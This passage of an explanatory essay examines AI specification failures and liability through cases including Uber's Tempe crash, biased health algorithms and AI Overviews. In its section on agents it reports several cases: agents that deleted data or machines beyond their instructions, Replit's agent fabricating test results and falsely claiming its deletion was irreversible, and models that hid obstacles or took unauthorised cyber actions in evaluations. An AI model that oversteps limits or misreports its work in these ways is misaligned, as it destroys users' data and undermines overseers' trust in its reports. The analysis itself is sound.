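The researchers caught the problem before any hospital used the models on patients. They found the rule that asthma lowers risk in a simple model that people could read, and concluded that their most accurate model, a neural network, must have learned it too. They knew ways to correct the network for asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive care, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They therefore chose logistic regression, a less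 accurate method that gives each factor a visible weight. It had also learned the asthma rule, but they could correct that weight by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the old datasets, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Patients whose records lacked a common blood test had a lower predicted risk too, probably because doctors had not ordered the test for people who looked healthy. If a hospital stopped ordering that test to save money, the model would predict lower risk for the hospital's patients even though they were no healthier.

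### The Tempe crash

The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did from the car's data. The main steps, from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), were these:

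| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
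| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of her earlier positions. Calculating how something is moving requires at least two positions, so the software kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. It then treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

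When the software finally recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres, and relied on the human operator to take over. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limit. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually before hitting her at 39 miles an hour.

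This was only loosely a data failure. The NTSB did not blame the training data, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators said they routinely saw people crossing the road outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them to expect it. But the software was not designed to treat crossing there as a pedestrian's possible goal. It could predict such a crossing only from the movements of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. The software also discarded data that could have made up for this gap in its rules.

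Uber therefore fixed the software by changing its design. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

#### The operator and the company

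The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down toward it. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

The NTSB attributed three contributing factors to the poor safety culture that Raji and Dobbe emphasise: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and too little protection against their complacency. It did not treat that culture as the probable cause. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors.

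Uber's own decisions had nevertheless left the operator as almost the only safeguard. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one so that it could run more test cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Uber also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Operator distraction was foreseeable because, as the NTSB pointed out, people are very poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails.

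### Google Photos

In June 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, which sorts users' pictures by what they show, had labelled him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". A Google engineer responded on Twitter within 90 minutes. Google apologised and removed the gorilla label and the ability to search for gorillas. *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People 'Gorillas'* (Time.Graphics, 2015) describes the removal as temporary.

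The label was still missing in January 2018, according to Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). Five years later, The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported that the app still could not find gorillas and neither could Apple's. Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the training data had not included enough photos of Black people.

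Adding such photos would have addressed that gap, but the mistake could still have recurred. An app that makes an error once in a million photos will make about a thousand errors in a billion. The objective may also have been partly at fault. A training formula that simply counts errors gives this insult the same weight as confusing two breeds of dog, although Google clearly considered it much worse.

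Removing the label was a sensible emergency measure, since few users need to search for gorillas. But it prevented only one offensive result and did not improve how well Google's systems recognised dark-skinned people. In 2020, a Google image-recognition service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun", but not when testers lightened the hand, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*.

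### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google began showing US users AI Overviews, summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. The system finds web pages related to a search, and a language model writes an answer based on them. One early overview recommended putting glue on pizza to help the toppings stick (Supercar Blondie, *Google responds to study suggesting millions of its AI Overviews*). The advice came from an old joke on the forum Reddit. Later that month, Google said it had limited the use of satire, and of users' posts where they might offer misleading advice.

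The feature has since become more accurate, at least on short factual questions. The AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches for The New York Times, whose article, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, appeared in the Miami Herald. The overviews were right 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model. But the share of correct answers not fully supported by their cited pages rose from 37 to 56 percent. Only 39 percent of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported, according to Oumi.

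Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that the test, which OpenAI had built, contained wrong answers. Such faulty labels can make a correct answer count as an error, but they probably explain only part of the 9 percent error rate. Oumi notes that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their usual result on a fact-checked version of the test.

The article also says that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That figure seems to assume that every search produces an overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found overviews for only 13.7 percent of 55,393 trending searches. If that rate and Oumi's 9 percent error rate applied to all of Google's five trillion searches a year, the total would be about seven million wrong answers an hour.

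Health questions give worse results. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and had a language model grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors. The overviews earned 54 percent of the points for accuracy. Where the doctors had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22 percent of overviews made it. These questions were often long and complicated, so the results do not contradict Oumi's. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care and found medical safeguards in only 11 percent of overviews.

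#### Would better sources help?

The obvious way to prevent mistakes like the pizza answer is to use better sources. Researchers disagree about how bad the current sources are. Xu and colleagues found that the cited websites were more credible on average than the others on the first page of results. Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited health pages scored worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six measures of credibility. The studies used different searches and measures of credibility, so both may be right.

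Unreliable pages still get through. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a fake blog post ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, and Google repeated the ranking a day later. Google said most such examples came from unrealistic searches.

But better sources would not correct an AI Overview that misreports a good source. Oumi asked Google when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction. Xu and colleagues broke overviews down into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11 percent of them. The credibility of the sources had little to do with how faithfully the overviews reported them. Google therefore has to check the summary against its sources as well as choose the sources carefully. It also has a legal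 reason to do so, since a German court held it liable for false overviews in June 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

### Health costs in place of health needs

Many US hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted how much each patient's care would cost as a proxy for how much care the patient needed.

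Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The disparity arose because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Suppose a hospital spends $1,000 per unit of need on one group and $800 on another, and the programme takes anyone with a predicted cost of at least $9,000. A patient in the first group qualifies with 9 units of need, but a patient in the second must have 11.25.

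#### Was it the data or the objective?

The data are arguably to blame, because the records came from a system in which Black patients had poorer access to care. If everyone had received the care they needed, cost would have been a much fairer guide to need.

But the records were accurate about cost, and so were the predictions. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. Even a perfect prediction of every patient's future costs would have missed the same people. The diagnostic test for a wrong objective therefore places the fault in the choice to predict cost. Unequal access explains why cost was a bad proxy, but the maker did not have to use it.

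Like the cost algorithm, the asthma model accurately predicted something other than what its users needed. It predicted who would die after receiving the usual care, but the hospitals needed to know who would die if sent home. Caruana notes that such a model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. The two cases differ in what the records contained. The maker of the cost algorithm could have predicted illness instead, because the records included patients' diagnoses. The pneumonia researchers had too few records of asthmatic patients going without intensive care, and withholding treatment to get more would have been unethical.

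The remedy depends on this difference. Collecting more cost records, or records from more Black patients, would only have made the algorithm better at predicting unequal spending. Without needing a new kind of data, Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the maker to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84 percent. For the pneumonia model, the hospitals could not have answered their question by predicting another outcome in the records, so the researchers had to correct the asthma weight using medical knowledge.

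The records remain incomplete even after the objective changes. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so an algorithm that predicts recorded illness can still underestimate that patient's needs. Correcting this would take better data, such as test results from people who seldom visit a clinic.

Whether poor data or the specification caused the failure could also affect a legal claim. A claimant might argue that corrupted training data are a manufacturing defect, meaning a departure from the maker's plan. The choice to predict cost was not a departure, because the maker intended the system to do that.

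## What happens when the user writes the instruction?

Every Roomba of a given model followed the same rules, so iRobot could test them before selling the robot. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software, takes its goal from an instruction the user types. Each instruction is a new specification, and usually nobody has tested it.

Even when the user writes the instruction, the maker trains the model to interpret requests and often decides which files and accounts the agent can change by default. The company that deploys the model may add its own standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which users rarely see. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on choices by two or three parties who may never have discussed the task.

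### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A 2013 experiment shows how much even a simple instruction leaves open. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement. The programmers were students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks to write a program that issued mock tickets, using the speed limits and the speeds a Toyota Prius had recorded on a commute. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and gave another a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

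Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, by the same researchers, reports that at the strict end, a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in an hour on a route where at most two police cars kept watch.

This can happen without a bug. Suppose the limit is 50 miles an hour and a car's speed, measured once a second, is 49, 51, 52, 50, 53, 57, 54, 49, 51 and 50.

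| Rule | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 6 |
| One for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 3 |
| One for each stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| One for each stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

All four programs give the same speed for the car, but they differ in what counts as one offence and how much speeding is tolerated, which police officers normally decide at the roadside. In the experiment, the car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit, so a program with no tolerance would have fined a driver who was trying to obey the law.

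All but one of the programmers said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The exception wanted to build in a back door for herself. The researchers recommended writing careful specifications and testing rigorously, but users who type requests to an agent rarely do either.

### Can a better instruction solve the problem?

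A language model has an advantage over these programs because it has learned from text how people normally use words. It may infer that a request to enforce the speed limit does not mean 500 tickets. But that inference is still a guess, and rewriting the request may only replace one ambiguity with another.

In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) imagines a woman who asks an AI adviser to manage her retirement savings. Its objective is to maximise her expected wealth, so it takes enormous risks. It would choose a one-in-ten chance of $20 million over a certain $1 million, because the gamble is worth $2 million on average, even though she would lose everything nine times out of ten. To fix the problem they noticed, the designers change the objective to maximising the probability that she has enough to retire comfortably. The adviser then makes her rich only on paper, with investments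 that she cannot sell without collapsing their price.

Nay suggests that instructions should refer to legal standards, such as a fiduciary's duty to act in a client's interests. Courts have spent centuries working out what such standards require in cases that nobody foresaw. When Nay tested models on questions drawn from US court opinions about this duty, OpenAI's newest model at the time got 78 percent right. A model from 2020 got 27 percent, which was worse than guessing. Nay expected scores to keep improving as models became more capable.

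Understanding a standard is necessary for following it, but it isn't sufficient. Some agents have broken much plainer instructions than a fiduciary duty.

### Agents that deleted data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building a web app with Replit, an online service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had spent nine days instructing the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, and then told it to freeze the code. He had also told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

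The agent could still write to the live database and deleted its contents. Dhaka Stream reported the loss of records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent also fabricated data and test results, according to the AI Incident Database.

The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion, which was false. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that also undoes database changes. Replit recovered the data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. Replit gave Lemkin a refund and promised to keep the agent away from live systems, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs. Masad also promised a planning mode in which users could discuss a project with the agent without letting it change anything.

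SFist (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" and had disregarded a directive to show him all proposed changes first. The reply is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because the same model had just given him a confident but false answer about recovering the data. But it shows that the model could restate the rule accurately after breaking it.

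An agent that obeyed Lemkin's instruction perfectly would have left the database alone, so the instruction was not at fault. The weakness was that the freeze existed only as a sentence in a conversation and did not change the agent's permissions. If Replit had designed the freeze to turn off the agent's write access, the database would have survived whatever the model did.

#### A lost instruction

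An agent can also lose an instruction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who led alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to review her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved. By her account, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation to fit the model's working memory, and the condensed version left out the instruction to wait. The agent started deleting emails. Yue, who called the incident a rookie mistake, could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

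The test inbox was a reasonable precaution but too small to trigger the fault. As with Replit's freeze, a permission that let the agent read but not delete emails would have worked even after the instruction disappeared.

#### A plausible clean-up

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, lost his live database the same month while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He was moving another website to the cloud account that hosted his courses. He managed the account with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to a file listing what exists. That file was on his old computer, so the agent created duplicates of existing resources, and he asked it to remove them.

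According to Grigorev, the agent then started using an older copy of the file, which listed the whole course site, and proposed having Terraform destroy everything on the list. Its stated reason was that this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. That sounded logical to him, so he did not stop it. The command deleted two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups.

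Amazon found a surviving copy and restored the database about a day later. Grigorev said he had relied too much on the agent. He added protection against deletion and took back control of destructive Terraform commands, both of which changed his own setup rather than Anthropic's product.

Here the user had a chance to object, but he would have needed to know what the file contained. Asking for approval is a weak safeguard if the person approving sees a plausible reason but no list of what will disappear.

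#### The wrong three machines

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model that July, describes a case in which the user's instruction was quite specific. The user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete remote virtual machines (computers simulated on a server) 1, 2 and 3. When the model could not find them where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, shut down programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

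OpenAI found this case in a simulation based on its internal traffic, so it is not evidence that a customer lost anything. The user had not said what to do if the machines were missing, but few people would read permission to delete three named machines as permission to delete any three. A short question to the user would have resolved the uncertainty.

### Three lines in Grok's instructions

An operator's standing instructions can do more damage than a user's request because they affect every conversation. On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

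xAI apologised four days later and published an explanation. It said that the underlying language model had not changed. An update late on 7 July had brought outdated code into use for 16 hours, and with it some instructions that xAI had not meant Grok to follow. The company tested different versions of the instructions to find out which lines were responsible, and it identified three. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

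According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values, and to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech. An instruction to match a post's tone is harmless when the post is a friendly question about football, but it calls for a hateful reply when the post is hateful. Microsoft's Tay picked up abuse from users because it learned from them, whereas an instruction to match users' tone was enough for Grok to do so without further training.

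Grok therefore caused harm largely by following some of its instructions, unlike Replit's agent, which caused harm by breaking one. Following instructions more closely would have prevented the deletion but might have made Grok's posts worse.

xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new instructions. Its explanation is plausible, but it makes the episode sound more accidental than it was. Somebody at xAI had written the line about offending people on purpose. Grok's published instructions had also recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on 8 July but did not list it among the causes. The company probably did not intend the results, but it did intend Grok to be provocative, and a few posts from hostile threads would have been an obvious thing to test.

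### How current models do

OpenAI's models have not improved steadily at staying within a user's instructions. OpenAI reported that in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. The company then built a test of whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is difficult or impossible, based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an AI system took unauthorised action during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, overstepped in 48 percent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In OpenAI's tests of browsing and office work, GPT-6 Astra was also significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions.

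The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a very different result. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 when asked to complete a simulated cybersecurity evaluation. To see what the model would attempt, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. The two tests used different tasks, so both results can be right, but OpenAI's zero does not mean that the model always stays within its limits. AISI also cites reports of incidents during testing at Anthropic and Meta, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

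OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that its newest models score about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

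Those omissions matter to anyone who delegates a task. If users hear only that the clean-up is finished, and not that machines 1, 2 and 3 are missing, they have no reason to check the result or correct the instruction.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is less reassured by the similar scores. The blogger expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenges facing models to become harder, so similar scores would mean that models are falling behind those challenges. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. This is a good reason to be cautious about the scores, although it does not show how often the models overstep in real use.

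### Who is responsible for a vague request?

One view is that the user is responsible, because the user chose the task, granted the access and was usually the only person who knew what the data were worth. A maker cannot inspect every customer's files or predict everything they will type. Users can also keep separate backups and test an agent on copies. Grigorev and Yue both largely blamed themselves, and Grigorev had seen the destructive command before it ran.

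The other view is that vague requests are part of a general-purpose agent's ordinary use. Companies sell these products on the promise that customers can say what they want in everyday language and leave the details to the machine. If customers had to anticipate every misunderstanding, they would be doing much of the work they had paid to avoid. The maker can also learn from accidents across all its customers, while each customer may see only one. The maker can make deletions reversible by default without knowing what anybody will ask for.

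*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* argues that when a government automates one stage of law enforcement, it should deliberately keep some human involvement and delay at another. An agent could follow the same principle by working quickly on anything reversible but holding deletions for a day. A delay would have helped even Grigorev, who approved a command he had misunderstood.

The case for holding the maker responsible is strongest when its agent breaks a clear limit, as Replit's did. Lemkin could perhaps have kept a separate backup, but he had asked for exactly the restraint he needed, and Masad accepted that the product should have made the deletion impossible. Users bear more of the responsibility when they remove a safeguard or approve a step after a clear warning. When an operator such as xAI writes the harmful instruction, it can hardly blame the user for that instruction, though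 users who deliberately provoke abuse may share the blame for what follows.

A maker might still argue that nobody could have predicted its agent's specific action. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may instead treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. After Replit, a maker would struggle to argue that it could not foresee an agent with write access deleting a database, even if it could not foresee the sentence that would lead to it.

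## Why does testing miss these failures, and do the repairs work?

How often a product fails partly determines what its maker should have foreseen, but outsiders rarely know the failure rate. Calculating it requires the number of failures and the number of times people used the product. Public records include only some of the failures and no usage counts.

### Counting incidents

The most comprehensive public record of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection that relies on news reports. It opened in November 2020 and had gathered more than 1,200 incidents and near misses when Hoffmann (2025) studied their causes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a similar monitor with AI-written summaries. One entry, *Roomba Test Robot Captures Private Images, Leading to Global Privacy Breach* (2022), concerns photographs that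 test Roombas took inside people's homes.

Hoffmann used earlier work on more than 200 incidents to identify six ways AI causes harm, then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images |
| Misuse | A user does harm with a system built for something else | Hateful imitations of celebrities' voices |
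| Attack | Somebody tricks or breaks into a system | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased results | Wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition |
| Failure of human oversight | A person who should correct the system does not | Reviewers who accept a flawed cheating detector's results |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does harm in the setting where someone uses it | Scheduling software that gave Starbucks staff unpredictable hours |

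AI failures played a part in 89 of the 200 incidents, more than any other mechanism. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one. The counts overlap because an incident could have several mechanisms.

Hoffmann's table has no separate row for specification failures. The Starbucks software saved the company money but ignored what staff needed. This harm is a side effect of an incomplete objective, but Hoffmann classes it as integration harm. Hoffmann counts an Arkansas formula for allocating home care as an AI failure because it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. The 89 AI failures therefore include other kinds of failure and leave out some specification failures.

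Random sampling makes the 89 a fair guide to the database, where the true share of AI failures is probably between 38 and 51 percent, but it can't correct for what the database leaves out. Hoffmann warns that journalists favour striking events and current controversies, so the database probably under-represents integration harm. In 2016, iRobot was hearing "a lot" about Roombas and dog mess, but the Newtons' accident was the one that became famous.

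Entries can also range in size from a single injury to thousands of unfair decisions. Even a perfect list of failures would not give a failure rate without a count of uses. Suppose the press reports ten accidents a year with robot vacuums and ten with robot mowers. If ten million vacuums run daily and 100,000 mowers run weekly, then per run, a mower is about 700 times as likely as a vacuum to cause a reported accident.

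In the forum post *Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims?*, rosehadshar (2023) pointed out that almost all the examples in collections of specification gaming come from demonstrations and toy environments. These examples show that such behaviour is possible, but they provide little evidence about products on sale.

#### Working out the causes

News reports rarely explain what went wrong inside a system. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposed a way for experts to infer it. An annotator first labels the system's goal, such as translation, which reports nearly always reveal. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal to judge which technology the system probably used, and finally labels the likely technical causes. The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential" and links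 it to the passage that supports it.

Pittaras and McGregor applied this method to 41 incidents, about 12 percent of the database at the time, and found an average of 3.78 technical causes in each. They marked about 51 percent of all labels as only "potential", meaning they were educated guesses. Goals are easier to identify, so the uncertainty is mostly in the labels for technologies and causes. If every goal label was certain, about 61 percent of those other labels were guesses. Disclosing this uncertainty is a strength of the method. But annotators who consult earlier labels may repeat earlier mistakes, and a list of nearly four causes per incident doesn't show which one a maker should have fixed.

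### How many clean runs are enough?

A maker can count its test runs, so it can at least calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If a robot fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with no failures in n runs, which is close to 3/n when n is large.

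Suppose a robot vacuum completes 30,000 test runs without spreading any mess. If it spread a mess in 1 of every 10,000 runs, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing all 30,000 (0.9999<sup>30,000</sup> ≈ 0.05). The maker can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. If a million customers run the robot every day, that still allows up to 100 ruined floors a day.

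The maker would need about three million runs without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure a day. A laboratory with 100 robots, each making one run a day, would take 82 years to complete them. As Waymo's school bus fault showed, a software update can also invalidate the evidence, because the earlier runs tested a different program.

The calculation also holds only if the test runs resemble customers' runs. If the laboratory has no dogs, 30,000 runs there without a failure don't show how the product handles dog mess. Apple's million hours of driving and crash data likewise didn't show how its phones would behave on ski slopes.

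Testing under deliberately difficult conditions is much more efficient than relying on ordinary runs. Suppose a robot meets dog mess once in 10,000 runs and spreads it every time. In 30,000 ordinary runs, testers would expect about three accidents, with a 5 percent chance of seeing none. A single run with mess on the floor would reveal the fault. But somebody has to think of putting it there and judge the result by the right standard. The Newtons' Roomba would have passed a test that measured only how much floor it covered.

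Makers of language models can also forecast rare failures from a smaller test, because running a prompt costs far less than running a robot. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a particular bad behaviour, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. A query with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly look safe in a single test. As the researchers sampled more queries, the largest of these probabilities rose predictably, so they could forecast failures among up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

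Forecasting helps make up for the shortage of test runs, but the tester still has to name the behaviour in advance. For example, a supermarket would not have learned from a forecast about chemical weapons that customers might type bleach into its recipe bot.

### Standards for machines that work as designed

Carmakers have an engineering standard, ISO 21448, for dangers that arise when nothing has broken. The International Organization for Standardization issued it in 2022 and calls its subject the "safety of the intended functionality". An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor.

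It recognises two weaknesses in a design. One is an insufficient specification, meaning that the designers' description of what the car should do is incomplete or wrong for some situation. The other is insufficient performance, as when a camera cannot see well enough in low sun. Either weakness may do no harm until a "triggering condition" occurs. An insufficient specification therefore counts as a source of danger even if every part meets its requirements.

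The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers analyse the known hazardous scenarios and change the design to reduce the risk. They also search for unknown ones, for instance by driving on public roads and running simulations. Before release, they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. They can never find every unknown scenario, so this argument depends partly on the kind of arithmetic above.

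Waymo's conflicting instructions fit the first weakness well. The triggering condition was a prediction that the car was blocking the bus. Cruise's accident involved both weaknesses, because poor sensing and a gap in the rules both contributed.

ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles. Household robots come under several narrower standards. In the IEC 60335 series on household appliance safety, the parts for vacuum cleaners and robotic mowers deal mainly with dangers such as electric shock, fire and moving parts. IEC 62885-7 covers how to measure a cleaning robot's performance, including how much dust it picks up, but a robot could do well on that measure and still ruin a rug.

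ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, comes closer. It addresses harm from a robot's wrong decisions and, where appropriate, extends to pets and property. But it focuses on robots that serve, physically assist or carry people, and a vacuum doesn't clearly fit any of those groups. A vacuum maker could still use the carmakers' method and have its engineers list what might be on a floor at night. Anyone who had owned a puppy would soon have suggested dog feces, the triggering condition in this case.

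### Ways to repair a product

Once a maker knows about a failure, it can give the product a way to detect the hazard. This addresses the cause directly, but the product's safety then depends on how reliably it does so. Waze could route drivers away from the Los Angeles fires only after somebody had reported a road closed.

A maker can also add a constraint, such as a penalty for an unwanted result. The constraint has to refer to something the machine can measure, which may be a poor proxy for the harm. In an example from Krakovna's list, included in rosehadshar's post, a hobbyist connected a neural network to a Roomba and rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors, hoping that it would learn not to bump into things. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back.

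Restricting where or when a product runs needs no new sensing. Cologne's ban on mowing at night works even if a mower can't recognize a hedgehog. But the restriction has to exclude the hazard, and iRobot's 2016 advice against scheduling a vacuum around accident-prone dogs did that only partly. *The new Roomba uses AI to avoid smearing dog poop*, a CNN report by Metz, describes how Chantelle Darby's Roomba spread a foster dog's mess through most of her home one night in November 2014. She and her husband replaced the robot and ran the new one in the daytime, but the dog eventually had another accident indoors and much the same thing happened.

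Another repair is to ask a person before the machine acts. Hoffmann's cases show how easily this fails. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people who had sat an English test for somebody else, and two employees had to agree before it invalidated a result. The software flagged 97 percent of recordings over three years, a suspiciously high rate. The reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas based on such results. Driver-assistance systems have given people even less chance to intervene. US investigators found many crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact.

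Asking a person works better when they have time, can see what is at stake and are free to disagree. Even then, the maker has shifted some of the work to them.

Withdrawing a faulty update is often the quickest way to repair software, as OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback showed. This requires a safe earlier version, which the 2016 Roomba lacked because its predecessors had the same fault.

The remaining options are to warn customers or compensate them. A warning helps only people who read it and can act on it. Compensation doesn't itself make the product safer, but having to pay for each failure gives the maker more reason to prevent the next one. The strength of that incentive depends on what the maker has promised to pay for.

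### The Roomba that avoids dog mess

iRobot used several of these repairs together. On 9 September 2021 it announced the Roomba j7+, which cost $849 with a self-emptying base, or $649 without one. According to the announcement by iRobot (2021), the robot was "guaranteed to detect and maneuver around" a new puppy's surprise in the hallway.

Colin Angle, then iRobot's chief executive, told CNN that the company had been considering ways to detect pet waste for more than five years. The options included capacitive sensors, which can measure things like pressure, and smell sensors. Over time, it became more realistic to fit the robot with enough computing power to recognise waste by camera.

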